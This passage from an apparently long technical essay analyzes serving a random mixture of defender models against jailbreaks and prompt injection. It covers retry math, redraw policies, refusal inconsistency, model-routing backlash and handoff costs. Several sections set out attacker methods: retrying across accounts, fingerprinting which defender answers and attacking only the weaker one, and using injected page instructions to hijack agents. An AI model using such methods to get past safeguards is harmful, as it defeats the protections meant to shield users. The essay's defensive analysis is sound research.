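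A draw per turn has a similar weakness. In the recipe example, D gives only step 1 and E only step 2, so an attacker who asks for the whole recipe in every message will have both steps after three messages on average. With a draw per conversation, the attacker needs three conversations on average, which is hardly more trouble. A draw per user stops an attacker who has only one account.

### What retries do to the guarantee

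A prompt that always breaks A and never breaks B succeeds on 41.7% of single tries against a mixture of 5/12 A and 7/12 B. If the service redraws the defender for each try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (7/12)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 66% for two tries, 93% for five and 99.5% for ten. A prompt that always breaks B and never breaks A has a 98.7% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries.

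The earlier example of 100 harmful requests shows how this affects the comparison with a single model. The same average success rates could arise if A and B fail on mostly the same requests but to different styles of attack, or if they fail on entirely different requests. The table shows how many requests the mixture loses in each case, assuming the attacker knows which style works on which defender and each defender always answers the same prompt the same way. A alone loses 40 and B alone loses 35, however many tries the attacker gets.

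| Tries per request | Same requests, new draw each try | Same requests, one draw kept | Different requests, new draw each try | Different requests, one draw kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| 2 | 34.0 | 37.1 | 55.3 | 37.1 |
| 3 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 64.5 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 39.3 | 37.1 | 71.9 | 37.1 |
| Unlimited | 40 | 37.1 | 75 | 37.1 |

If each try draws a new defender and the attacker has unlimited tries, the mixture fails on every request that any member fails on. If the two defenders fail on different requests, the mixture fails on 75, about twice as many as either defender alone.

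Keeping one draw for all the tries limits the loss to 37.1, the weighted average of what A and B lose on their own, but that is still more than B loses. Keeping one draw can also be worse than redrawing when the attacker has only two tries. An attacker who tries role-play and then encoding on the same defender is sure to hit its weakness on most of these requests, while redrawing between tries might pair each style with the defender that resists it.

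Real defenders sample their answers, so attackers can also break a single model by retrying. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plain harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, 20 times each. In 454 of the 3,504 pairs of request and model, the model complied at least once. In the median of those 454 pairs, an attacker would need about two tries to get a harmful answer. Suppose a prompt breaks A half the time and B a tenth of the time. Within five tries, it succeeds 97% of the time against A alone, 41% against B alone, 79% against the mixture if the service redraws the defender for each try, and 64% if it keeps the first draw. Under either policy, the mixture is much easier to break than B alone.

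Counting whether any try succeeds makes sense when the attacker needs only one answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. For indirect prompt injection, the average success rate matters more, because many users' agents may read the same malicious page and each compromised agent is a separate loss. The mixture can still hold that average down. If each agent keeps one defender for its whole task, an attack that beats only A will compromise about 42% of the agents that read the page.

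A developer can also make tries more expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bills for some requests that its safety classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A service could also draw a defender for each user only once a week. An attacker with one account would then need five weeks to get the five draws that give a 93% chance of meeting A, but an attacker with five accounts would need only a day.

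### Working out which defender is answering

The 22.5% guarantee for the mixture of A and B assumes that the attacker commits to a style before the draw. With a draw per conversation, this assumption holds only for the first message, because the attacker can then examine the reply. If the attacker has the weights of both defenders, about a hundred tokens can be enough to tell them apart, as the earlier calculation of shares showed. Without the weights, the attacker can send the same harmless question in each of 50 new conversations and look for two groups of replies. About 21 should come from A and 29 from B, and the attacker can use any reliable difference in wording to identify which defender is replying.

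The attacker can then open each conversation with the test question, close it if the wrong defender answers, and attack only when the right one does. Reaching defender A takes 2.4 conversations on average. The encoding attack succeeds against A 40% of the time, so the mixture is now as weak as its weakest member. This strategy is harder to detect than repeated attacks, because a monitor that flags accounts with many refused requests would record only harmless questions and a few attacks.

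A new draw for every turn prevents this, since the attacker learns nothing about the next defender from the last reply. But it also lets the attacker try again against a newly drawn defender with every message. The choice therefore depends on what the developer can limit. If the developer can detect repeated attacks within a conversation and block the user, a draw per turn is better because it hides which defender comes next. If messages are unlimited but new accounts are hard to get, a draw per user is better, although the attacker can then study one fixed defender and try any successful attacks on other people's accounts.

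### A formula for inconsistency

Suppose a user sends the same prompt twice, and the service makes a separate draw each time. Defender *i* refuses the prompt with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. The chance that one call gets a refusal and the other an answer is

2E[*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)] + 2Var(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where E and Var are the mean and variance over the defenders, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. To derive it, write *m* for the mixture's overall refusal rate, E[*p*<sub>*i*</sub>]. Two separate calls disagree with probability 2*m*(1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 2*m*². Since *m*² = E[*p*<sub>*i*</sub>²] − Var(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>), substituting for *m*² gives the formula.

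The term 2E[*p*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)] is ordinary sampling noise, the disagreement users would see if the service never switched defenders between the two calls. Mixing adds the variance term, which is zero when all the defenders refuse the prompt equally often, even if they refuse it half the time. The next table applies the formula to a mixture of 5/12 A and 7/12 B.

| A refuses | B refuses | Sampling noise | Added by mixing | Total disagreement |
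|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 5.8% | 0% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 10% | 28.0% | 1.9% | 29.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 18.0% | 31.1% | 49.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 48.6% | 48.6% |

Mixing adds very little inconsistency when the defenders differ moderately. It adds the most, 48.6 points, on a prompt that one defender always refuses and the other never does. A mixture is safer because its defenders fail on different prompts, so a developer can't get much of that benefit without some of this inconsistency.

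The defenders agree on most harmless requests. In the earlier example, A refused 2% of them and B refused 3%. If each defender always refuses the same requests and the two sets don't overlap, the defenders disagree on 5% of harmless requests, and a user who repeats a randomly chosen one gets a different verdict 2.4% of the time. If B refuses everything that A refuses, they disagree on only 1%, and the verdict changes 0.5% of the time.

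Where users see the added inconsistency depends on how often the defender is redrawn. If it is redrawn every turn, answers can conflict within a conversation. If it is redrawn for each conversation, the inconsistency appears when someone asks the same question again in a new conversation. If it is drawn once per user, the inconsistency appears only when two people compare answers.

### Refusals already vary in single models

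Larsen's results give a rough estimate of the sampling noise. The 20 runs of each request used five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got more than one label across the 20 runs.

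Many of those changes come from varying the temperature, which a deployed service would normally hold fixed. When only the seed changed, 7.8% of requests got more than one label at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. These figures include any request where at least one of five answers differed, so they overstate how often two answers disagree. Larsen also reports that, on average, 94.2% of the answers at temperature 1 matched the most common label for their request, which implies that two calls would disagree roughly 8% to 12% of the time. At temperature 0, they would disagree roughly 3% to 5% of the time.

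Some of the variation is between partial compliance and one of the other labels. Merging partial compliance with refusal lowers the share of requests with mixed labels over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%, and merging it with full compliance instead lowers the share to 17.8%. Larsen found that the judge was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text five times at temperature 0 for 154 requests, and the judge gave differing labels to the responses for 9 of them.

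The instability is concentrated in requests where it is unclear whether an answer would do harm. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen sorted the requests into topics by keyword search, so the groups are approximate. The prompts were undisguised requests, and Larsen did not test larger models.

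Serving a mixture would add to this baseline. If two defenders always reached opposite verdicts on a tenth of such requests, mixing them in the proportions 5/12 and 7/12 would add 4.9 points to the average disagreement, raising the baseline at temperature 1 by around half. Nobody seems to have measured how often members of an attacker-defender population consistently reach opposite verdicts.

### Services that switch models

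The closest thing to a served mixture in public use may be Blended (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Blending Is All You Need*). It was built for Chai, a platform where people chat with bots for entertainment, and for every turn it picked one of three models at random with equal probability. Two of the models had 6 billion weights and the third had 13 billion.

Lu and colleagues assigned thousands of new users to each system and followed them for 30 days. Blended kept users more engaged than any of its three members or GPT-3.5, a much larger model. Engagement means how much of their time visitors spent interacting with the chatbot. So drawing a model at random each turn doesn't necessarily put people off, and these users may even have liked the variety. People who chat for fun may welcome a changing style, but someone who asks twice about a drug interaction will not. The test didn't measure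 refusals, contradictions or safety.

Automatic routing, in which software picks a model to suit each request, has drawn more complaints. OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 in August 2025. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many users resented losing control and that some suspected the company of trying to deceive them. OpenAI restored an older model, GPT-4o, for some paying users. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, told Goldman that the router might send parts of one query to different models and so produce subtle contradictions, but could not confirm this.

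These complaints are weak evidence about inconsistency, because users were also upset about losing their favourite models and about the quality of the new one. The router's later history is also inconclusive. OpenAI removed it for free users and those on its cheapest subscription in December 2025, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* attributes to cost and to people's unwillingness to wait for slower models. OpenAI has since let users with access to the model picker for GPT-5.5 turn automatic switching on or off.

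OpenAI began testing a second router in September 2025. This one is closer to a defender mixture because its purpose is safety. When a conversation turns to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT may answer a single message with a different model and then return to the usual one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the change. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one user who objected to "silent overrides" and said adults should be able to choose their own model.

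Users seem to have been as angry about the secrecy and lack of choice as about the answers. With a random draw, they would at least not feel that the service had judged their message, but they still couldn't see or control the switch.

### Openness against a secret draw

Anthropic now tells users when it switches models. When a safety classifier flags certain requests to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, an older and less capable model answers instead. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the older model unless the user switches back, and users can turn off automatic switching.

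According to WinBuzzer (2026), Anthropic apologized after a backlash over a hidden safeguard on another model, Claude Fable 5. It had secretly changed answers to users it suspected of distillation, which means using Claude's outputs to train a competing model. Researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. Anthropic now visibly sends such requests to an older model, although WinBuzzer notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe.

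*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) argues for "route receipts", a record attached to an answer that shows which model or service path produced it. It reasons that people rely on AI advice more sensibly when they can judge where it came from. It suggests a small indicator for consumer chat and detailed data for software developers. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't test whether people trust a service less when its refusals vary.

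A defender mixture can't be fully open in this way, because its protection depends on hiding which defender was drawn. The developer can disclose that it uses a mixture and publish the probabilities, since the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows them. Naming the defender in use is more dangerous. If the defender is drawn per conversation or per user, the attacker can use the name to choose the next attack. If it is drawn every turn, the name doesn't reveal the next defender, but it still helps the attacker learn each defender's weaknesses.

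A reasonable compromise would be to give each answer an encrypted code that identifies the defender and that only the developer can read. Users could quote the code when they complain. It should look different every time, or an attacker could tell that two answers came from the same defender.

A developer could directly measure how inconsistency affects trust by giving some users the mixture and others a single defender with the same overall refusal rate, much as Lu and colleagues assigned new users to different chatbots. Comparing how often the two groups complain, repeat a question or leave would separate the effect of inconsistency from that of refusals.

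### When one defender continues another's work

If the service redraws within a conversation, the new defender has to continue from replies it did not write. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar et al., 2026) measures how this affects ordinary performance, using nine commercial and open models. One model wrote every turn but the last, and another wrote the last. The paper compares the results with those from the second model writing the whole conversation.

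On a test of following accumulating instructions, switching changed the success rate by between about −8 and +13 percentage points. About a quarter of the switches had a statistically significant effect, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance. Most of the large changes were improvements, because a strong model's earlier turns helped a weaker one. On a test of answering questions about a passage, the changes were at most about 4 points.

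Models from one family may be a better guide to sibling checkpoints. Switching among three GPT-5 models changed results by at most 1.3 points on the passage test, but on the instruction test the change ranged from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 10.6. The effect is probably smaller for defenders trained from one base model, because they usually don't differ in size and ability as those three models do.

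Khraishi and colleagues also noticed that the second model sometimes stuck to earlier answers instead of checking the passage again. A defender might similarly follow the previous defender's refusal or compliance. This would make a conversation look more consistent than the formula predicts, since it assumes two fresh calls. It would also help an attacker, because getting a weak defender to comply once would make later defenders more likely to comply. Their tests didn't include harmful requests, so this remains a guess.

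Switching models can do more harm in agent work, because a task can take dozens of steps. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched between a cheaper and a stronger model partway through software repair tasks, using one pair of Claude models and one pair of GPT models. When the stronger model took over with the full record of the work so far, it recovered only 47% of the quality gap between the two Claude models and 36% of the gap between the two GPT models. For the Claude pair, this handoff cost $1.61 a task, while starting again with the stronger model cost $0.90, including the cost of the abandoned work.

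Erasing the weaker model's record but keeping its changes to the code worked better, and recovered 64% and 84% of the gap. When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it kept 50% and 79% of the stronger model's advantage with the stronger model's record, but only 28% and 53% without it. Defenders of equal ability would avoid much of this loss, but a mixture of a very capable defender and a much weaker one might not.

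Switching models can help when it follows a plan. *MTRouter* (2026) describes a router that learns which model to use at each turn of an agent's task. It settled into stable patterns, using GPT-5 for about half of the early turns on a set of simulated science tasks and giving more of the final turns to another model. Random draws don't take the stage of the task into account, so they may switch models at a bad time.

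Prompt injection is the strongest reason to keep one defender for a whole task. Suppose an agent reads a page with hidden instructions that A always obeys and B always ignores. With one draw per task, the attack succeeds 42% of the time. If the service redraws at each step while the page stays in the agent's context, each draw is another chance for A to read the instructions, and the attack succeeds within five steps 93% of the time. Keeping one defender also preserves the prompt cache.

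### Developers who build on the service

A product built on a mixture is harder to test. A company may check a prompt once, see an answer, and release a product that refuses the same prompt for some users. A tester needs six separate draws to have a 95% chance of seeing both A and B at least once. If one defender in the mixture handles only 5% of calls, the tester needs 59 draws for the same chance of seeing it.

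Single models need repeated tests as well. Larsen found that one answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the most common verdict of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, and 90.3% at temperature 1. A company can therefore get nearly repeatable verdicts from one model by lowering the temperature. This doesn't work for a mixture, because when A and B give different verdicts on a prompt, a single test matches the more common verdict only 58% of the time at any temperature.

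The service could let customers fix the defender for their own account, but an attacker would use the same option to pick the weakest one. It could restrict the option to customers whose identity it has checked, but they would lose the protection of the mixture, because anyone attacking their products would face a fixed defender. Drawing one defender at random for each customer has the same drawback, though it doesn't let the attacker choose.

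### Unequal treatment

Drawing the defender once per user gives some people worse service than others for no reason they could discover. If A refuses 2% of ordinary harmless requests and B refuses 3%, someone assigned to B gets 50% more refusals. The gap can be much larger on particular topics. Suppose A always refuses a nurse's questions about overdoses and B always answers them. Whether the nurse can use the service for work then depends on a draw made when the account was opened, and a colleague with the same questions might never have a problem.

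Protection is also unequal, because users assigned to a defender that is weak against hidden instructions run a higher risk every time their agent opens a malicious page, while others run almost none. More frequent draws spread both the refusals and the risk evenly over time, but make each user's answers less predictable.

A developer can reduce the inequality without redrawing more often by limiting how much the defenders differ on harmless requests. It could measure each defender's refusal rate on medicine, law, security and other sensitive subjects separately, and exclude any defender that is much stricter than the rest on one of them. This would also remove some of the inconsistency that users notice most, and would reduce safety only if the excluded defender was stopping attacks that the others let through.
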